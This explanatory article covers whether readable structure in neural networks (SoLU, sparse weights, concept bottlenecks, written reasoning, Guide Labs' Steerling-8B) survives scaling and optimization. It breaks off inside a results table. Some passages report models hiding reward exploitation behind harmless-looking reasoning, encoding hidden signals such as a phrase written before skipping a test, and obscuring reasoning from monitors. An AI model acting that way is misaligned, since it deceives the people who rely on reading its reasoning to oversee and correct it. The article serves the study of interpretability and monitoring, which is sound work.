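# Whether built-in legibility survives scaling and optimization pressure

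## Readable structure by design, and the two pressures on it

Built-in legibility is structure that developers impose on a neural network during training so that people can read part of its computation without reverse-engineering it. Developers may hold most of the network's connections at zero or make its predictions pass through a list of concepts with human names. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to read whether or not developers planned it. Researchers disagree about how long this legibility lasts. As developers make models larger and train them harder, the important computation may stay in the readable parts or move into parts that nobody can read.

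The interest in readable models predates today's language models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced it to a mismatch between the score that training optimizes and what people care about when they use the model. In one of Lipton's examples, from work by Caruana and colleagues, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The prediction fitted the data, but a hospital that relied on it to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' risk low. Test accuracy does not expose this kind of error, but someone who can see how the model uses asthma might catch it.

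### How a network computes and learns

A neural network performs many simple calculations in sequence. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and the weights, with a few other learned numbers, make up the model's parameters. Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next. In an image model, early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

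Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers start from random values and measure the model's error with a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually low when the model gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact comes next. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, so the update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. The formula has no term for readability unless a developer adds one, so a tidy network and a tangled one with the same loss count as equally good.

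Most leading language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a series of blocks. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each block then applies an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP layer, a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have already contributed to the stream for each of its dimensions.

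A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "inside a quoted string". Reading a network would be much easier if each neuron stood for one feature, but many do not. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

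### Explaining a finished network, or training a readable one

Most interpretability work tries to explain a network that has already been trained. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with each method. A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present, but the model may never use it. Sparse autoencoders with different random starting points find different sets of features in the same model. The paper attributes both problems to ordinary training, which doesn't encourage a network to form the tidy units that these methods are meant to find. Madsen and colleagues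 work at Guide Labs, which builds inherently interpretable models, so they have a stake in the comparison. However, it is well established that a network can contain information it doesn't use.

The alternative is to make readability part of training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this in criminal justice and healthcare, saying that explanations of opaque models tend to prolong bad practice. In a survey of language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a model as readable by design only if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A model that only displayed concept names beside its predictions would not qualify.

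Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output and by how much, and does not extend to every neuron. Even in a model that passes the test, the layers that compute the concepts can remain as opaque as in any other network.

### Four kinds of structure

Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU) in 2022 as an activation function that favours one feature per neuron. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax value. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, with the largest number getting the largest fraction. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). SoLU therefore weakens features spread across many neurons much more than features on a single neuron.

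In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. With so few connections, a person can trace a circuit, the set of neurons, channels and connections that carries out one behaviour. In the circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark, one neuron detects any opening quote, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention layer copies the quote type to the end of the string.

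A **concept bottleneck model** predicts human-named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applied this design to knee x-rays. The model predicts ten clinical variables from the image, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and computes the arthritis grade from them. A radiologist who spots a wrongly predicted bone spur can correct its value and see the grade change. Later versions add unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels, and sometimes a channel for whatever the concepts fail to capture. Papers often call this channel the residual, but it is unrelated to the residual stream.

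**Written reasoning**, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained it by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This was enough for a large Google model to set a new record on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Developers have since trained models to reason this way at length.

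Written reasoning, unlike the other cases, was introduced to improve performance rather than to make models readable. Wei and colleagues mentioned a window into the model's behaviour as one of several attractions. People can read the text because it is ordinary language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. They also give a reason to expect the text to carry real computation. Within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the written tokens, which serve as working memory. This argument implies that some reasoning will be in the text, but not that it will be in English.

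Readability began as a by-product, but at least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has since had to work for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning and trained for consistent language.

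Fluent text can also be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Monitorability is the broader term for how well a reader of the text can predict properties of the model's behaviour.

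### Scaling and optimization pressure

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and computing power. A model with more parameters has more neurons in which to represent things outside the readable part. If it also has more layers, it can carry out longer calculations in a single pass, with no written step. But a bigger model may also have capacity to spare, so that a constraint that cripples a small model does little harm to a large one. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, and Gao and colleagues found in their survey that researchers had tested most designs only at small or moderate scale.

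Optimization pressure is training's push towards whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward, and it can grow while the model stays the same size. Longer training means more updates, any of which may strengthen computation that bypasses the readable part. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower dataset, where the original constraint may no longer apply. For example, a hospital adapting a concept model to its own scans may have no concept labels for them. When reinforcement learning bases the reward only on the final answer, illegible reasoning gets the same reward as clear reasoning that reaches the same answer.

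Developers can also put pressure on the readable part directly, for instance by penalizing suspicious sentences in written reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which such penalties led a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept exploiting flaws in its reward. The pressure can also be unintentional. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please human raters may change the reasoning too.

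The two pressures tend to occur together, since a company that builds a larger model usually trains it harder as well, but they call for different responses. If size destroys legibility, success in a small model is weak evidence that a large one will stay legible. If training does the damage, developers might prevent it by changing what they reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from size alone, so the possibility that training does the damage is hard to set aside. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on reinforcement learning as inconsistent, with models learning to obscure their reasoning in some settings and staying legible in others.

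### How legibility can fail

**Computation moves to an unread channel.** Suppose a bank's loan model bases its decisions on three named values, "income", "debt" and "payment history", plus an unnamed leftover channel. After a year of further training, the leftover channel carries the applicant's postcode and determines most refusals. The three named values are still accurate, but changing them hardly affects the decision, and an auditor who tries this will notice. When a model reasons in writing, the unread channel is its internal activations. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks AI companies to disclose enough about their designs for outside scientists to judge whether much more complex reasoning could happen in the activations without appearing in the text.

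**A concept can keep its label while the information it carries changes.** A triage model might have a concept called "cough", scored from 0 to 1. During fine-tuning, the second decimal place could come to record whether the patient smokes, which researchers call leakage. A doctor who sees "cough: 0.7" would have no reason to suspect this. The auditor's test from the loan example would not detect it either, because changing the value does change the output. Madsen and colleagues observe that an attribution can correctly predict the effect of an edit even when the human description of the concept is incomplete. Written reasoning can have a similar problem, called hidden encoding or steganography, in which the text carries information that its ordinary reader does not notice. For example, a coding model might come to write "let me be careful here" only when it is about to skip a test.

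**A model can be too large to read even if each of its parts is readable.** An engineer who spent a minute on each connection could read a sparse spam filter with 400 connections in a working day, but would need more than two centuries to read one with 40 million equally clear connections. Lipton argued that supposedly transparent methods have this problem in general, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Real circuits take longer to read than the spam filter. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits that they had picked for their apparent simplicity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which improves each explanation but doesn't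 reduce the number of explanations needed.

Researchers hold four views on how these failures will play out. Some expect training to bypass any readable structure that reduces performance. Others think developers can train legibility in from the start, and that it improves as models grow. A third group thinks no list of human concepts can cover everything a capable model needs, so an unlabelled channel is unavoidable, but developers can keep it harmless. A fourth thinks legibility lasts by default until training starts to reward losing it.

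## The view that costly structure gets bypassed

A constraint that makes one part of a network readable may also remove something that helped the network predict. Any change elsewhere that restores the lost accuracy will then lower the loss, so training will tend to make that change whether or not people can read the result. The readable part would stay readable but contribute less to the network's predictions. If the developer prevents that change, training may find another, and if the developer prevents all such changes, the model will stay less accurate than an unconstrained one.

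This argument is persuasive only if readable structure makes a network less capable. The main reason to expect that is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. If each feature needed its own neuron, the network would have to drop some of them.

### Why overlapping features lower the loss

Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use themselves as an example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Language models have information about several of these researchers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A neuron reserved for one of them would almost never be active.

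A feature usually corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, and features along such directions do not interfere with one another. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m, but the features then interfere. A readout for one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

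Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores

h = f₁ − f₂

and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where ReLU is an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readouts are 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network treats both as absent. That happens with probability p², and both readouts are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that kept the first feature and always treated the second as absent would have an error of p.

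At p = 0.5 the two schemes do equally well. At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The advantage is a factor of 1/(2p), so it grows as features become rarer. It also depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without any prompting. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

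x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ expands them, and b is a learned offset. When features were common, a network with m dimensions kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more than m of them on overlapping directions. Other toy networks shared neurons for calculation as well as storage. One with 40 neurons and 100 features learned to compute absolute values this way, although each absolute value takes two neurons without sharing.

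Calculation gains less from sharing than storage does. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision that must handle any task in a certain family of logical problems. The number of outputs such a network can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially.

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by adding an activation penalty to the loss function, but the networks then reconstructed their inputs less accurately. They expected the drop in performance to be large in a real language model.

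Evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody has a list of the true features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found features such as the phrase "social security" spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models.

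### Anthropic's softmax linear unit

In June 2022, three months before the toy models appeared, the AI company Anthropic published its test of SoLU, the activation function that weakens features spread across many neurons. The researchers used it in each MLP layer of full-sized language models:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, and * multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

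SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but Elhage and colleagues found that the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers then added LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. With this change, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The new models did somewhat better on arithmetic and somewhat worse on trivia questions.

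A four-neuron layer is enough to show what LayerNorm may have undone. In the table, the first and third neurons are active together, once weakly and once strongly.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

For the weak pattern, softmax gives each active neuron e/(2e + 2), or about 0.37. For the strong pattern it gives e⁴/(2e⁴ + 2), or about 0.49, which SoLU multiplies by 4. SoLU therefore widens the gap between the two patterns from a factor of four to more than five. LayerNorm then erases the gap, because the mean and standard deviation of (a, 0, a, 0) are both a/2, so the result is (1, −1, 1, −1) for any positive a. Later layers receive the same signal in both cases, but the researchers read the neurons before LayerNorm, where the weak pattern looks like background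 noise.

The cancellation holds in general. Softmax divides every entry by the same total, and LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of a list, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The exponential still amplifies strong neurons relative to weak ones in the same list. With inputs (4, 0, 1, 1), the result after both steps is about (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57), and the two weakly active neurons are almost indistinguishable from the inactive one. With inputs (0, 0, 1, 1), the result is (−1, −1, 1, 1), and the same two neurons stand out. Elhage and colleagues suggested that their models had come to use two tiers of features. Some were each represented by a single neuron and dominated whenever they were present. Others were spread over many neurons and had a large effect only when no single-neuron feature was active.

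One researcher looked for the hidden tier in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, by sorting about a thousand examples of text that activated it. After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm. The team concluded that smuggled features explained at least part of the recovered performance, but no experiment separated this effect from that of the improvement in scale they had originally wanted. The episode fits the bypass argument well but doesn't prove that a bypass caused the recovery.

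*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes the SoLU result as a sign that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact. It treats this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers.

A more recent design also shows that a local constraint can leave much of a layer hard to interpret. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes an MLP layer in which every unit computes either "A and B" or "A and not B". These rules are easy to read, but A and B are themselves polysemantic, except for a small readable subset.

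### What raters made of the neurons

Elhage and colleagues also compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes. At each size, raters from the research team saw 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron, reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

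In models of up to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

The weaker result in the largest model fits the expectation that readable structure fails with scale, but the researchers did not know its cause. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't identify in two minutes. Such neurons would still be interpretable, but with more work. The researchers also thought that something about depth or optimization might weaken SoLU's effect. The sample is small too. With 60 neurons per model, 33% and 42% are 20 and 25 neurons, and that difference is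 roughly compatible with either no gain or a gain as large as in the smaller models.

After publication, the team became more pessimistic about the measure because further experiments suggested that a neuron's strong activations are a poor guide to its other activations, especially once a design pushes the strong ones to be clean. Any smuggled features would be in the weak activations. In the toy networks that computed absolute values, many neurons similarly responded to one main feature when strongly active and to a mixture when weakly active. Shi and colleagues also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent themes in the top examples for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

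Despite these problems, the researchers considered SoLU a net gain. It helped them make progress on the first MLP layer, where they had made almost none before, and they found neurons with specific roles, such as one that fired on numbers only when the numbers counted people. They worried most that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could easily think they had seen every feature.

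Equal test scores may also hide a loss of capacity. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared SoLU models with ordinary ones by joining layers from one to layers from the other. It conjectures that SoLU reduces the hidden layers' capacity in a way that ordinary task scores do not easily reveal.

### Interference in the connections

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the neurons that store them. Even if every feature were readable, features in different layers would still have to connect through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. These connections can include interference weights, which do nothing useful or even raise the loss. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in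 general rather than on one example.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated how strongly each token directly promotes each possible next token by multiplying the matrix that writes tokens into the residual stream by the matrix that reads predictions out of it. The 4,096-token vocabulary gives about 16.8 million connections, but the residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the two matrices contain about 2.1 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each connection independently, and strengthening a useful one also changes others.

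The strongest of these connections from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. That pair never occurs in the training data, so whenever the connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. However, someone who tried to read the model's rules from its largest weights would mistake this connection for a rule.

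Turner and colleagues hoped that deleting the interference would leave a model people could read. They rewrote the whole transformer as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, then deleted those with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still left about 50 million connections for a single layer. Nearly half of all connections in a random sample helped on average, so a better method of deletion would probably not solve the problem. The team suspects that a different choice of features would need fewer connections. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

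The experiment implies that constraining features alone may not be enough to build legibility into a model. A developer could give every feature a clear meaning and still be unable to tell from the weights which features influence which.

### Superposition and model size

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition is part of the reason larger models perform better, even though larger models have more neurons and might be expected to need it less. They trained toy networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues and used an optimizer setting to make superposition weak or strong.

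When superposition is weak, the loss comes from features the network drops. A wider network can keep more features, but each one it adds is rarer than the last and reduces the loss less. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.2, where m is the width, so doubling the width lowers it by about 13%. When superposition is strong, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from interference between them. The typical squared overlap between feature directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. In this toy setting, a network without superposition falls further behind one with superposition as both get wider, which would help explain why SoLU alone hurt larger models more.

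To compare the theory with real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + L₀

to four families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size. They obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts. The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the final matrix that produces predictions, so it does not identify what drives the loss in the layers between. Liu and colleagues themselves expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

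*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalizes the theory, and *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) connects superposition to how the loss falls during training.

Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They believe nGPT, an architecture that trains faster by keeping its internal vectors at a fixed length, already does this. If they are right, competition over cost gives developers a reason to pack features more tightly, and methods that separate features to make them readable have to compete with models that perform better because their features are packed together.

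### When training might leave the structure alone

Some illegibility does not improve a model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can still put several features on the same neuron, and training can leave them there. A constraint that separated those features would not reduce performance, so training would not favor ways around it.

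Sharing neurons among features doesn't always help either. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network that Braun and colleagues trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. The network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the task had accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task. It handled half the features and ignored the others when trained with ordinary squared error, but spread its neurons across all of them when the loss penalized large errors more heavily. Whether training produces superposition therefore depends on the objective as well as the number of neurons.

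How much a model loses by avoiding superposition also depends on which resource is scarce. In the toy-model argument, the scarce resource is neurons, but developers mostly pay for computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into groups and runs only a few groups on each token. Elhage and colleagues considered the extreme case in which inactive neurons cost the developer nothing. A developer could then split a shared neuron into several dedicated ones and avoid the interference without using more computation. They thought this case too optimistic for real hardware, but they expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition than ordinary ones. Superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in their toy networks, so they concluded that a model might be able to do without it entirely if developers could make the resulting loss small enough.

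## The view that legibility can be trained in and grows with scale

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones. This challenges the assumption behind the bypass argument that readable structure makes a model worse. On many datasets, a large number of models reach nearly the same accuracy, and some of them are probably simple enough for people to read.

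Guide Labs makes a related argument about language models. In August 2026 it described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that divides each prediction among about 135,000 concepts, a quarter of which have human-readable names. Madsen and colleagues report that this structure carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. They also found that larger models separated the concepts more cleanly and relied on them for more of each prediction.

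### Many models with the same accuracy

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have about the same error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss falls below a chosen threshold. Two models in the set can rely on different variables and have quite different structures.

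Rudin illustrated this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced a model with only three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar accuracy and similar rates of each kind of error.

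CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm includes another rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, so a readable model can exist without anyone having found it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) studies when such a model must exist, and proves that under certain assumptions a large Rashomon set contains simpler models.

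*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains the reasoning. If a complicated model has low error, models that make almost the same predictions also have low error, so they belong to the Rashomon set too. If a simpler family of models can closely imitate the complicated ones, some of its members will be among these low-error models.

Noise in the data makes this more likely. Suppose an outcome follows the curve x + 0.1x² plus random noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the straight line y = x has an expected squared error of 1.002 and the true curve has one of 1, so a few hundred data points would rarely be enough to distinguish the two models. Without noise, the errors are 0.002 and 0, and the curve is clearly better.

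Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. She puts image recognition and language in that group and notes that extremely complex neural networks dominate both. Her argument is mainly about data such as criminal records and loan histories, so it gives little direct support to similar claims about language models.

Language is a less clear case than images, because the same words can continue in many ways, which makes next-token prediction noisy. The argument's other condition is that a readable family of models can closely imitate the complicated ones. This is harder to meet, because no list of rules comes close to imitating a large language model.

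A readable model doesn't have to be small. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites models that classify images by comparing them with known cases and are as accurate as unconstrained networks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) allows exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model. Guide Labs set out to show that language models need not be one of these exceptions, keeping a full-sized transformer and changing the training objective.

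### How Steerling divides a prediction

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to restore randomly hidden tokens using the rest of the text. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, finishing each block before starting the next. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often spans several words, and a model can handle such concepts more easily if it fills in a whole phrase at once. The concept module also works in autoregressive models, and the team tested both kinds.

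The module needs a list of named concepts before training starts. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages of text, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped similar tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, and had the language model name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

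Names written by a language model can sound sensible without matching anything a person would recognize, so Guide Labs tested them with human annotators. Annotators who saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second, blind test of 34 concepts, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the same words. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The second test supports the way Guide Labs named its concepts, but it compared the names with text, not with anything inside a trained model.

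Steerling's transformer layers work in the usual way. They produce a final hidden state h, a vector from which an ordinary model would compute its output directly. The concept module divides this vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each named concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, combines 101,196 unnamed concepts in the same way. The leftover term ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

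The model gives every possible output token y a score by multiplying the hidden state by a vector W_y that belongs to that token:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A higher score means a higher probability. Because the calculation uses only multiplication and addition, the named part splits further into one number per concept, kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). For example, if "football" has an activation of 0.8 and its direction gives 5 when multiplied by the vector for "goal", the concept adds 4 to the score for "goal". In the final version of Steerling, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute at each position, so a person has at most 160 concept terms to read.

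The three parts add up to h by definition, so the equation would hold even if the concepts contributed nothing and the whole prediction came from ε. Whether the result is readable depends on how small ε is and whether the concepts match their labels.

Unlike SoLU, Steerling does not discourage superposition. It has about 135,000 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many of them must overlap, but training settles in advance which direction belongs to which named concept. The leftover term preserves any information the concepts miss. The team kept it because a small model without it was much less capable. In their survey, Gao and colleagues say that designs with such a side channel give up some structural fidelity in exchange for capability.

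### What training rewards

Steerling's training minimizes the sum of four losses, each with a weight of 1 during its main training run:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

**Language modelling loss (L_LM).** This is the ordinary objective, applied to the hidden tokens.

**Concept loss (L_concept).** This loss compares the model's named concepts with the labels. A label gives the passage in which a concept occurs, but not the word that expresses it. The model therefore combines the concept's activations at all the hidden tokens in the passage:

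1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the activations of a single concept at successive hidden tokens. Three activations of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to bring the result close to 1, so the model can learn for itself which words express the concept.

The **reconstruction loss (L_rec)** trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of h that the named concepts would leave unexplained if they matched their labels. If the unnamed concepts reproduce that part perfectly and the named concepts do match their labels, ε is zero.

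The **independence loss (L_indep)** penalizes statistical dependence between the named concepts (k̂) and the unnamed ones (û). Without it, an unnamed concept could duplicate "football" and stay active after a user switched off the named version. The penalty adjusts only the unnamed concepts, so the named ones stay tied to their labels.

Training also puts pressure on the leftover term by randomly dropping parts of it, which discourages the model from relying on it.

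The language modelling loss encourages leakage because it rewards any information that improves predictions. To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaces the predicted concepts with the correct labels before the model computes its output. It does this every time at the start of training and later reduces the rate to half the time.

Madsen and colleagues compared two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, one that kept substituting labels half the time and one that stopped altogether. The two had about the same validation loss and the same results on two capability tests. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the named concepts' directions matched their names, the first scored about 3.7 and the second about 2.6. This is close to what one would expect from Rudin's argument, since the training choice made one model much easier to read while both performed equally well.

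### Four measures of legibility

Madsen and colleagues track legibility with four numbers. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss on text the model did not see in training. Lower is better for both.

The third is concept contribution, the share of an output score that comes from concepts and not from the leftover term:

contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

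The vertical bars mean absolute value. If the named concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 1 and the leftover term adds 1, the contribution is 5/6, or about 0.83. The team averages this over many predictions. Named and unnamed concepts count equally, so a high value doesn't mean people can read most of the prediction.

The fourth measure, known concept alignment, is the 1-to-5 scale from the substitution experiment. For each named concept, the team finds the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. A language model then rates how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. For "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "paperback" and "ISBN" would fit well. None of the four training losses rewards this match directly, so a high rating is some evidence that the names describe what the directions do.

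### The scaling experiment

To see how the module behaves as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The underlying transformers ranged from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. In each family, the team set four compute budgets and spent each budget in several ways, from a small model with a lot of text to a larger model with less. It then estimated the lowest loss that each budget could buy and fitted a power law:

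lowest loss = a × C^α

Here C is the amount of compute. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute increases. If the cost of legibility grew with scale, the models with the module should have a less negative α than those without it. They had a more negative one:

| Family | α without the module (90% interval) | α with the module (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
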